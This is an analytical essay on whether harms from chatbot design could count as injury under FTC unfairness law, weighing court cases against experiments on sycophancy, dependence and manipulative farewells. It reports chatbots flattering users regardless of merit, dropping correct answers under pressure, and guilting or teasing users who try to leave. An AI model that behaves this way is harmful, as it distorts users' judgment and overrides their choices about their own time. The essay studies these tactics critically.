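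As evidence, the complaint quoted a 2018 email from an Epic employee about the previous year's customer-support cases. The words "kill myself" appeared in 834 of them, and "suicide" in 485. Some cases came from players who had been told to kill themselves. One parent wrote that an online friend had told their nine-year-old son he was going to kill himself that night, and that it "shook him to the core". The counts are a crude measure of injury, because players may use such phrases as jokes and the two counts may overlap, but the email suggests that Epic's staff knew about the problem. The complaint's paragraph on suicide and self-harm mentions no diagnosis, treatment or death, so the FTC was evidently willing to treat a frightening conversation as part of a substantial injury to a child.

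Wilson supported the case against Epic but emphasized different harms. Her statement describes three criminal prosecutions of men who met children through Fortnite, including one who coerced a child into sending sexual images. She accepted the unfairness charge because she had reason to believe Epic knew of a substantial risk and "did not take simple steps" to address it.

Epic settled, so no court decided whether exposure to talk of suicide is a substantial injury. A chatbot case could be stronger in one respect, because the company's own model writes the messages its users receive, whereas strangers wrote the messages that upset Fortnite's players. But some of the worst harm in the Epic case came from adults who abused children or traveled to meet them, which a chatbot cannot do.

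### LabMD and intangible injury

*LabMD* is the main obstacle to a case based on distress alone. A file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, exposed the personal details of 9,300 people, and a data-security company downloaded the file. In 2016 the FTC held that this disclosure was itself a substantial injury. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the agency had no evidence of economic or physical harm and relied on the "emotional, subjective impact" on the people affected.

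LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which suspended the FTC's order while it considered the appeal. *Court grants stay in FTC v. LabMD*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2016), reprints the main passages of the court's decision. The judges doubted that section 45(n) covers intangible harms like those the FTC had found. They cited the 1980 statement and a 1993 Senate report, which says that emotional impact and more subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair".

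The court had these doubts even though, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage, it was applying the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the FTC could expect less deference today.

The Eleventh Circuit never resolved those doubts. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018), it assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's conduct was unfair, then struck down the FTC's order for not identifying a specific practice to stop. *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case* points out that the ruling left open which kinds of consumer injury count.

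The 2018 opinion said that a finding of unfairness must also rest on a well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. Section 45(n) contains no such requirement and gives public policy only a supporting role. Even so, a complaint that might come before the Eleventh Circuit should name a legal source. The court was willing to assume that the ordinary law of negligence would be enough.

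*Accusearch* and *LabMD* can be reconciled because the evidence of harm differed. The people whose telephone records Accusearch sold suffered stalking and expense as well as distress. In *LabMD*, the FTC had no comparable evidence of tangible harm. A regulator who could prove only that a chatbot hurt its users' feelings would have a weaker case, like the FTC's in *LabMD*.

### Bad advice, dependence and damaged relationships

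The 1980 statement does not mention worse judgment, dependence or damaged relationships, but each can lead to an injury that counts. If a flattering chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication or to put their savings into a hopeless business, the injury is the resulting relapse or lost money. A user who only becomes more certain of a mistaken opinion has probably not suffered a substantial injury.

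Dependence on a chatbot can harm a user's health and income, as when someone cannot cut back, stops sleeping and loses a job. But a user who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day and is otherwise well may simply be choosing to spend time that way. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it does not bring unfairness cases to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions".

Damage to a relationship is harder to prove as an injury because a breakup usually has several causes and is sometimes a good decision. The injured person may also be a spouse or parent who never used the chatbot. That need not defeat the claim, since the people whose money Qchex's users stole and the people whose telephone records Accusearch sold were not necessarily customers of those companies either. But they were harmed through bank and telephone accounts they held as consumers, and it is less clear that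 a neglected spouse has been injured as a consumer.

### Small losses to many people

Under a footnote in the 1980 statement, an injury can be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people". McKeown repeated this rule in *Neovi*, where the trial court could not say exactly how many checks were fraudulent. Qchex had frozen more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The appeals court held that this was enough to show substantial harm.

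*Neovi* therefore supports the use of estimates. It says less about how small each person's loss can be, because those checks averaged about $2,600.

A chatbot case could involve much smaller sums. The total injury is the number of users, multiplied by the share whom the practice causes to lose money, multiplied by the average loss. In the following example, every input is hypothetical:

- A companion app has 2 million users.
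- The company tests two versions. In a year, 15 percent of users buy extra messages when the chatbot pleads with them to stay, and 10 percent do when it does not. The pleading therefore affects 5 percent of users.
- Each affected user spends $12 on the extra messages and gets nothing of value from them.

2,000,000 × 0.05 × $12 = $1,200,000 a year

The estimate depends most on the difference between the two versions. If the FTC counted everyone who bought messages in the first version, it would get $3.6 million, three times the true figure, because two-thirds of those buyers would have paid anyway. The estimate also assumes that the messages are worthless. If the affected users valued them at $5, the loss would fall to $700,000. Section 45(n) sets no minimum sum, so the FTC would have to argue that the total is substantial.

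Adding up small harms does not change what kind of harm they are. If a million people feel briefly guilty about saying goodnight to a chatbot, the harm is still emotional impact. The 1980 statement also says the FTC is not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms".

### Rare deaths and the word "likely"

Death is the most serious harm, but very few users suffer it. In its *LabMD* decision, the FTC said it would consider both the probability and the seriousness of an injury, so a practice could be unfair "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low" (quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the agency relied partly on *Wyndham*, in which a federal appeals court had considered the "probability and expected size" of consumer harm. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, disagreed with the FTC when it suspended the *LabMD* order,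 because it did not think "likely" could describe "something that has a low likelihood".

For a product with millions of users, this disagreement may matter less than it seems. Suppose the design of the hypothetical app adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each user each year. With 2 million users, the expected number of added deaths is two a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such death in a year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent, so a death is likely even though each user's risk is very small.

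Section 45(n) refers to injury "to consumers", in the plural, so the FTC could argue that the app meets the test even under the Eleventh Circuit's reading. The same argument would have been weaker in *LabMD*, where it was doubtful that anyone would be harmed. A court could still decide to assess the risk to each user. The FTC would also need evidence of the added risk, which is only an assumption in this example.

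The FTC also cited *International Harvester* to support its reading of "likely", but the tractors there had already burned people, one of them fatally, so the agency did not have to predict an injury. A regulator with proof that a chatbot's design contributed to a death could rely on "causes" in section 45(n) and avoid the argument about probability.

### Is lost time an injury?

Engagement-maximizing design takes up users' time, and De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that farewell tactics keep people chatting. A company could reply that users give their time in exchange for a free service. Television and novels also take up people's time, and writers end chapters on cliffhangers so readers will continue. People who stay because they are enjoying themselves have lost nothing. If the FTC treated every regretted hour as an injury, it could object to almost any successful entertainment.

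Even if users give their time in exchange for the service, a company can take more than they agreed to give. Users who type "I think I'll log off now" have said how much time they want to spend, and a chatbot that pressures them to stay is pushing them past that limit. McKeown's opinion describes consumers as injured "by a practice for which they did not bargain", which fits this situation fairly well. The defense is also weaker for an app that charges a subscription, since its users already pay money.

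*Neovi* offers limited support for counting lost time as an injury. The trial judge had found that getting money back from a bank took victims "a substantial investment of time, trouble, aggravation, and money", and McKeown quoted the finding with approval. But thieves had already taken those victims' money, and the court did not suggest that lost time alone would have been enough.

The reply about overcharging is persuasive where users have tried to leave, but it does not put a value on the time they lost. Ten extra minutes a night adds up to about 61 hours a year. Some users will be glad they stayed, while others will have given up sleep or homework. A regulator would have a stronger case if it treated the lost sleep or failed schoolwork as the injury and used the extra minutes to show how the design caused it.

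## What experiments show about harm

The strongest evidence on whether a chatbot's design harms people comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to different versions of the chatbot. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference probably comes from the version they used.

How to interpret a trial also depends on what the comparison group gets. An order against flattery would leave users with a less flattering chatbot, so the most useful trial for a regulator compares the same chatbot with and without the flattery. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot tests whether the whole product does harm, but the allegation is that the flattery does. Some of the studies appear to disagree because they used different comparison groups.

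### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a dispute from their own lives, such as one over excluding someone or meddling in another person's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

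In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". On seven-point scales afterwards, participants who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25 percent) more in the right than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points (about 10 percent) less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior. They trusted the chatbot more, rating its competence about 8 percent higher and its integrity about 9 percent higher.

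In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects were larger here, with participants who read the flattering reply rating themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points more in the right in the two experiments. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, but only 50 percent did after a flattering one. These messages are the closest the experiments come to measuring behavior, although participants were only imagining the dispute.

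A warm, chatty style did not change how people judged the dispute, and neither did telling them a human had written the reply. The content of the advice seems to matter most. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

The main weakness is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the 1.04-point gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot, which was instructed to condemn the user whatever the story, a design no regulator would require. The flattering chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025.

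The experiments also measured intentions immediately after one conversation. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologized or whether any relationship suffered, and they chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid causing distress. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment, but they did not measure the kind of injury the FTC would have to prove.

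### Stronger opinions

Flattery can also harden political views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. The first included the groups that the quarrel experiments lacked. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, it assigned 1,083 Americans to one of four short conversations with GPT-4o. One chatbot validated the participant's views on gun control, another questioned them, a third discussed gun control without special instructions, and the fourth talked about cats and dogs.

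Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. A complaint about an ordinary commercial product could therefore rely on the figures for the validating chatbot only if it showed that the product behaves like that chatbot.

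The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used newer models, including GPT-5. One of them tested the effects of praise and facts separately. Users' opinions became more extreme when chatbots supplied only facts favoring their side than when chatbots supplied opposing facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, it made no such difference whether they validated or disagreed with the user. A regulator worried about users' beliefs should therefore focus more on which facts a chatbot leaves out than on its praise.

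Rathje and colleagues also found that the validating chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Shifts of this size could matter to public debate if they lasted and spread across millions of users. But a firmer opinion is probably not a substantial injury in itself.

### When a flattering chatbot improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann obtained the most important contrary result. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to a standard chatbot and some after talking to a more sycophantic version.

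The standard chatbot flattered users by any reasonable measure, and gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet users with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when they had no chatbot. If flattery had simply pushed them further the way they were leaning, their choices should have ended up further apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) Users moved closer together in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in only one. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive choices apart.

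This is probably because even a flattering adviser passes on useful information. Someone who leans toward a poor investment may hear three arguments for it and two against, and the two against may be new to them.

However, the added flattery made the chatbot less helpful. The more sycophantic version brought users together less than the standard one did, although it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version that flattered less than the standard one, so their experiment cannot show how much better a candid chatbot would have done. Their tasks also lasted only a few minutes and involved small sums or hypothetical choices. A person deciding whether to stop taking medication has more at stake and may not want to hear the arguments against stopping.

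According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2026 study by Sun and Wang found that a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained more of their trust but left their attitudes toward self-driving cars largely unchanged. Flattery's effect on beliefs seems to depend on the subject and on what else the chatbot tells the user.

### Can flattery produce delusions?

In the most severe reported cases, users become convinced of something false and lose touch with reality. Researchers can't ethically run a trial that tries to make people delusional, so they have studied milder errors and built mathematical models. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model of "delusional spiraling", in which a user proposes an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms again. In the model, even a user who updates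 their beliefs correctly on each new piece of evidence can become confident of a falsehood.

A simpler invented example shows how agreement can build false confidence. A user thinks there is a 10 percent chance of having found a pattern that predicts share prices. The user assumes that a candid adviser would agree 80 percent of the time if the pattern were real and 40 percent of the time if it were not. Each agreement then doubles the odds in the user's mind:

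odds after *n* agreements = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.40)ⁿ

The user goes from 10 percent sure to 78 percent after five agreements and 99 percent after ten. But if the chatbot agrees whatever the truth is, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be 10 percent sure. The user calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is candid and that each agreement is fresh evidence.

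An experiment in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports a mild version of this process. It used a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule. People tend to look for examples that fit their first guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as showing that AI may strengthen this habit.

Users who expect flattery can discount it, which would break the spiral. Conlon and Schwardmann think roughly this happened in their experiment, where people who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the advice than people who used it less. If so, newcomers and people whose illness makes it hard to discount praise are at the greatest risk. None of these studies included a clinical diagnosis, however. They make it plausible that flattery contributes to some delusions, but don't show how often that happens or whether it affects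 people who were not already becoming ill.

### The month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI

Dependence takes time to develop, so a single conversation is a poor test of it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for four weeks. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

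Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These are the trial's most alarming results, but they are correlational, because participants chose how long to chat.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which partly addresses the possibility that heavy users were already lonelier. The adjustment does not account for changes during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have both talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier, even if the chatbot did no harm.

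The comparisons between randomly assigned versions were less alarming. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the expressive voice were slightly less dependent than people who used text, by 0.11 on a five-point scale, and slightly less lonely. This counts against the idea that any emotionally engaging design causes dependence. However, the design itself changed how long people chatted, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for time removes that effect and gives up some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

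Participants as a whole ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours every night.

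### Varying how hard a chatbot seeks a relationship

A larger British trial changed the design feature that critics blame for dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built five versions of Meta's Llama model. Some expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while others were formal and distant. The team did this by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and then adding or subtracting it:

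*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the pattern, and λ is the dose, which ran from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. This method let the researchers vary one trait in measured steps while keeping the same underlying model.

They assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. About 89 percent finished. Compared with people who had the distant versions, people who had the relationship-seeking versions:

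- felt 6.04 points more sadness, on a scale of 100, when conversations ended;
- felt 10.34 points better understood;
- relied on the chatbot 2.71 points more;
- expressed 5.83 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future.

Meanwhile, the warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this to patterns in addiction research, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less.

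The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. About 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, since some people would show opposite trends by chance. The difference between versions is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with a relationship-seeking version than with a distant one, or one extra person in every 23. The difference was larger, about one extra person in 11, when a relationship-seeking version with emotional conversations was compared with a distant version with political conversations. The classification is not a medical diagnosis, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which reach statistical significance more easily than two-sided tests.

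The moderate dose of λ = 0.5 produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary products were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

The trial found no corresponding damage to health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between the relationship-seeking and distant versions of the chatbot was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A combined measure of loneliness and social connection differed by 0.04, and the interval included zero. These intervals are narrow, so making the chatbot more relationship-seeking had at most a very small average effect on mental health over four weeks of short conversations.

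In one slightly negative result, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the people who discussed politics had improved, and those who discussed their emotions had stayed about the same. That comparison was not randomized, but the pattern looks more like a missed benefit than harm.

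This trial offers evidence for both sides of an unfairness case. It is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, which a company could otherwise blame on lonely users. But attachment alone is probably not an injury, and a company would certainly cite the trial's finding of no average decline in health. The FTC could answer that ten minutes a day in a supervised study is a weak test of a product that some people use for hours.

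### How long farewell tactics keep people

Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye have the clearest effect on behavior. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the researchers' audit of real apps. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

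| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 |

All five messages kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed this message's effect and found it just as strong after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic does not require a long attachment to the chatbot.

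The researchers attribute the extra messages to curiosity and anger; enjoyment ratings did not explain them. They also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of these, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. This weakens the defense that people who stay have changed their minds.

Even the most effective message, however, kept people only about 82 seconds longer than the polite farewell did. If that happened every night for a year, it would add up to about eight hours. Nobody has tested whether the tactic keeps working when a user sees it every night. The setting was also artificial, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and some may have had no strong wish to leave. The experiments showed that the tactic works, but they did not establish an injury because they did not measure sleep, spending or health.

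### Why trials can miss rare harm

A trial with about a thousand people can detect a small change in the average but miss serious harm to a few. If 1,000 people use a design and none is seriously harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that when there are no cases among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/*n*. Among 800 million users, a risk of 0.3 percent would mean 2.4 million people seriously harmed.

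Ethics boards, monitoring and short sessions also protect participants in the trials, and people in a crisis are less likely to enroll or to finish. The reassuring averages are therefore weakest as evidence about the users who appear in lawsuits. But a regulator can't treat this gap in the evidence as proof of harm, and has to look elsewhere for evidence of rare harm.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

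The largest numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 how many of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed certain signs of distress or attachment in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
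| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. Small errors also matter, because if the detection method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would add about 800,000 people to a row.

These figures measure how common a problem is among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. In any week, many people think about suicide, and some will tell a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night.

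To judge whether the 1.2 million figure is evidence of harm, the FTC would need to know the rate of suicidal planning among similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or who used a differently designed version. If the rate among similar non-users were also 0.15 percent, the figure would be no evidence of harm. If it were 0.20 percent, ChatGPT's users would be doing better than the others. If it were 0.10 percent, there would be 400,000 more people planning suicide among ChatGPT's users than expected, and the FTC would still have to rule out the possibility that people in distress are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

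OpenAI could make a much better comparison with A/B tests like those it ran on the flattering GPT-4o update. A test on 1 percent of 800 million weekly users would include eight million people, thousands of times as many as the academic trials. Counting conversations about suicide or signs of psychosis in each group would show whether the new version changed their frequency, which the prevalence figures cannot show. The count would miss harm that users never mention.

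The figures still show that the company can detect users in distress and that even a small increase in risk could affect many people. Once other evidence has connected a harm to the design, both points are relevant to how serious the harm is and what the company knew.

### Case reports and lawsuits

A transcript from a lawsuit can show in detail how a chatbot might have contributed to a death. It may show, for example, that the user disclosed a plan, the chatbot encouraged it, and the user acted soon afterward. Researchers would not be allowed to test this in an experiment. However, lawsuit transcripts cannot show how often this happens, because people do not sue over conversations that ended well.

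Interviews also can't show how common a harm is unless the participants are a random sample. The 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were not, so although one had a companion that threatened suicide, we can't conclude that about 6 percent of users receive such threats.

A single case can prove that a product injured someone if the mechanism is clear enough. In *International Harvester*, engineers could reproduce the geyser of fuel and explain each burn. Suicide and psychosis usually have several causes, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with a different chatbot. A case about one death will therefore depend on the details of the conversation, medical testimony and the company's test results. Until a court has examined that evidence, a complaint's account of the cause is only an allegation.

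### Harm shown, by design

The table lists the main experimental results for each design. All the participants were adults.

| Design | What researchers showed | In whom | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | 800 people in the US discussing a real conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | 1.04 points up and 0.49 points down on seven-point scales, compared with a disapproving chatbot |
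| Flattery | Political views became more extreme and more certain | People in the US discussing political issues (Rathje and colleagues) | 2.68 and 4.04 percentage points; no significant rise in extremity from standard GPT-4o |
| Flattery | A flattering chatbot moderated choices, but extra flattery weakened this benefit | 1,510 people in the US making economic decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Opposed users 0.22 standard deviations closer together than with no chatbot |
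| Cultivated dependence | Attachment rose, with no detectable change in emotional or social health | 2,028 people in the UK over four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | 6.04 points more sadness at parting, on a scale of 100; one extra person in 23 with signs of dependency |
| Farewell tactics | Users stayed after saying goodbye, and not because they enjoyed it | 1,161 people using a test chatbot once (De Freitas and colleagues) | 26 to 82 seconds longer than after a polite farewell |

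## Could an adult user reasonably avoid the harm?

A practice is not unfair if the people it injured could reasonably have avoided the injury. Chatbot companies' best argument is that an adult who dislikes a chatbot can close it. Cases about termites, checks and children's games show how much courts expect consumers to do to protect themselves.

### What counts as a free and informed choice

Between 1966 and 1975, the pest-control company Orkin sold termite guarantees that lasted for the life of a building as long as the owner paid a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it began telling about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by at least 40 percent. In *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Clark, 1988), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increase was unfair. The FTC had considered what customers could do both before and after the injury.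 Consumers can protect themselves beforehand if they have reason to expect the harm and a means of avoiding it, and they can limit the damage afterwards if they know of a way to do so.

Orkin's customers could do neither. Nothing in their contracts suggested that the fee might rise with inflation. Orkin canceled the increase for some 21,500 people, but it told customers this was possible only if they complained. Clark rejected Orkin's argument that customers could have switched to a competitor, because Orkin had no evidence that any competitor would have offered the same fixed price. On this reasoning, consumers can avoid harm by switching to a rival product only if it offers roughly what they would otherwise lose.

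In *Neovi*, Judge McKeown asked whether consumers had "a free and informed choice". Qchex argued that people could have gone to their banks once they discovered the fraudulent checks. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that some people probably never noticed the withdrawals, and that even those who got their money back had gone without it in the meantime.

The closest case to a chatbot concerned Amazon's Appstore, where children playing games could spend their parents' money on imaginary goods. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the FTC's case, partly because it had notified customers about in-app purchases. Judge Coughenour refused in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Coughenour, 2014). According to the complaint, customers saw the notice only if they scrolled down the page, and a child could dismiss the first pop-up about a charge by pressing "Get Item". Coughenour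 reasoned that such a notice did not prove that customers had freely chosen to run the risk.

The court ruled against Amazon in 2016. In excerpts of the ruling published by the FTC, the judge found that most consumers had not known about in-app purchases when Amazon introduced them, so it was unreasonable to expect them to watch for charges in apps labeled "FREE". According to Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges*, the court rejected both parental controls and refunds as ways of avoiding the injury, and counted the time customers spent pursuing refunds as a further injury.

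Orkin's customers did not know the fee would rise, Qchex's victims did not know someone was writing checks on their accounts, and Amazon's customers did not know a game was charging them. A chatbot company can distinguish these cases because its users read every message. But the farmers in *International Harvester* could hear their fuel tanks hissing and still did not know what the sound meant. A judge would have to decide whether chatbot users understand what is happening well enough to protect themselves.

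### Can users notice flattery?

Some users can avoid the harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who caught ChatGPT flattering them. They noticed replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Fantastic" whatever the quality of the question. Some tested the chatbot on their own writing, whose faults they already knew, and others compared its answers with books, search results or other chatbots. These checks take little effort, which helps the companies' case. However, the accounts come from people who had already become suspicious, so we cannot tell from them how many users never become suspicious.

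Experiments suggest that many people do not distinguish flattery from fair judgment. Cheng and colleagues examined how participants in their experiments on quarrels described the chatbot afterwards. About 7 percent of those who used the flattering version called it objective, unbiased or neutral, compared with 8 percent of those who used the other version, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than nine in ten people in each group did not mention objectivity at all, so the result does not show that most of them were fooled. Atleson suggests that some people might be fooled because machines seem impartial, which tends to make people trust their answers.

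In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, gave one no special instructions, and made the other two sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. On a test of truthfulness in which a user kept pushing back, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

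Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary version. People evidently did not penalize a chatbot that abandons correct answers under pressure, but these tasks gave them little chance to notice it, since the policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, had no correct answers.

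Other findings from the same study favor the companies. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their finished emails. If flattery didn't affect these outcomes, there was little harm for users to avoid. The one finding against the companies was that people who discussed policy with the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the ordinary version, which suggests that an ordinary chatbot may leave some overconfidence in place.

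Some people prefer a flattering chatbot even after trying the alternatives. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

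A company would argue that people who use a flattering chatbot have made an informed choice, and for those who want pleasant company that is probably true. The argument is less convincing for people who want advice. They can notice praise more easily than missing information, and Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make opinions extreme. Users can therefore reasonably avoid gushing compliments, but they would struggle to avoid a calm, well-written answer that omits the case against them.

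### Can users leave?

Farewell tactics are much easier to notice, because the chatbot objects right after the user says goodbye. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared after the chatbot's reply, and participants only had to click it and confirm to leave. The manipulative farewells still kept them in the conversation longer than a polite one did.

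Some users kept talking out of politeness. Among people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative farewell, 42.8 percent answered politely. The figure rose to 54.2 percent when the chatbot had begged them to stay, saying it existed only for them. One participant, whom the chatbot had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". A company could fairly reply that politeness toward a machine doesn't force anyone to stay, and that anyone can stop being polite to it.

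Curiosity is a slightly better reason to doubt that people chose freely. The most effective message promised "one more thing" before the user left. In the second experiment, people who received it after a 15-minute conversation rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for people who received a polite farewell. Both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57. A user can't tell whether the message is worth hearing without staying for it. But this obstacle lasts only a minute or two, and someone who encounters it every night will probably learn whether such messages are worth staying for.

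Users who resent such tactics can also quit the app. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to read a short goodbye exchange on a fictional companion app and then rate how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticize it to others.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) | Intention to criticize it to others (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 45.6 | 35.5 |
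| Fear of missing out | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |

The last three rows support the companies. A chatbot that begs or threatens makes people want to leave, so the company that sells it should lose customers to competitors. Competition offers less protection against the most effective tactic, promising one more thing, which is the table's example of fear of missing out. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more likely to quit.

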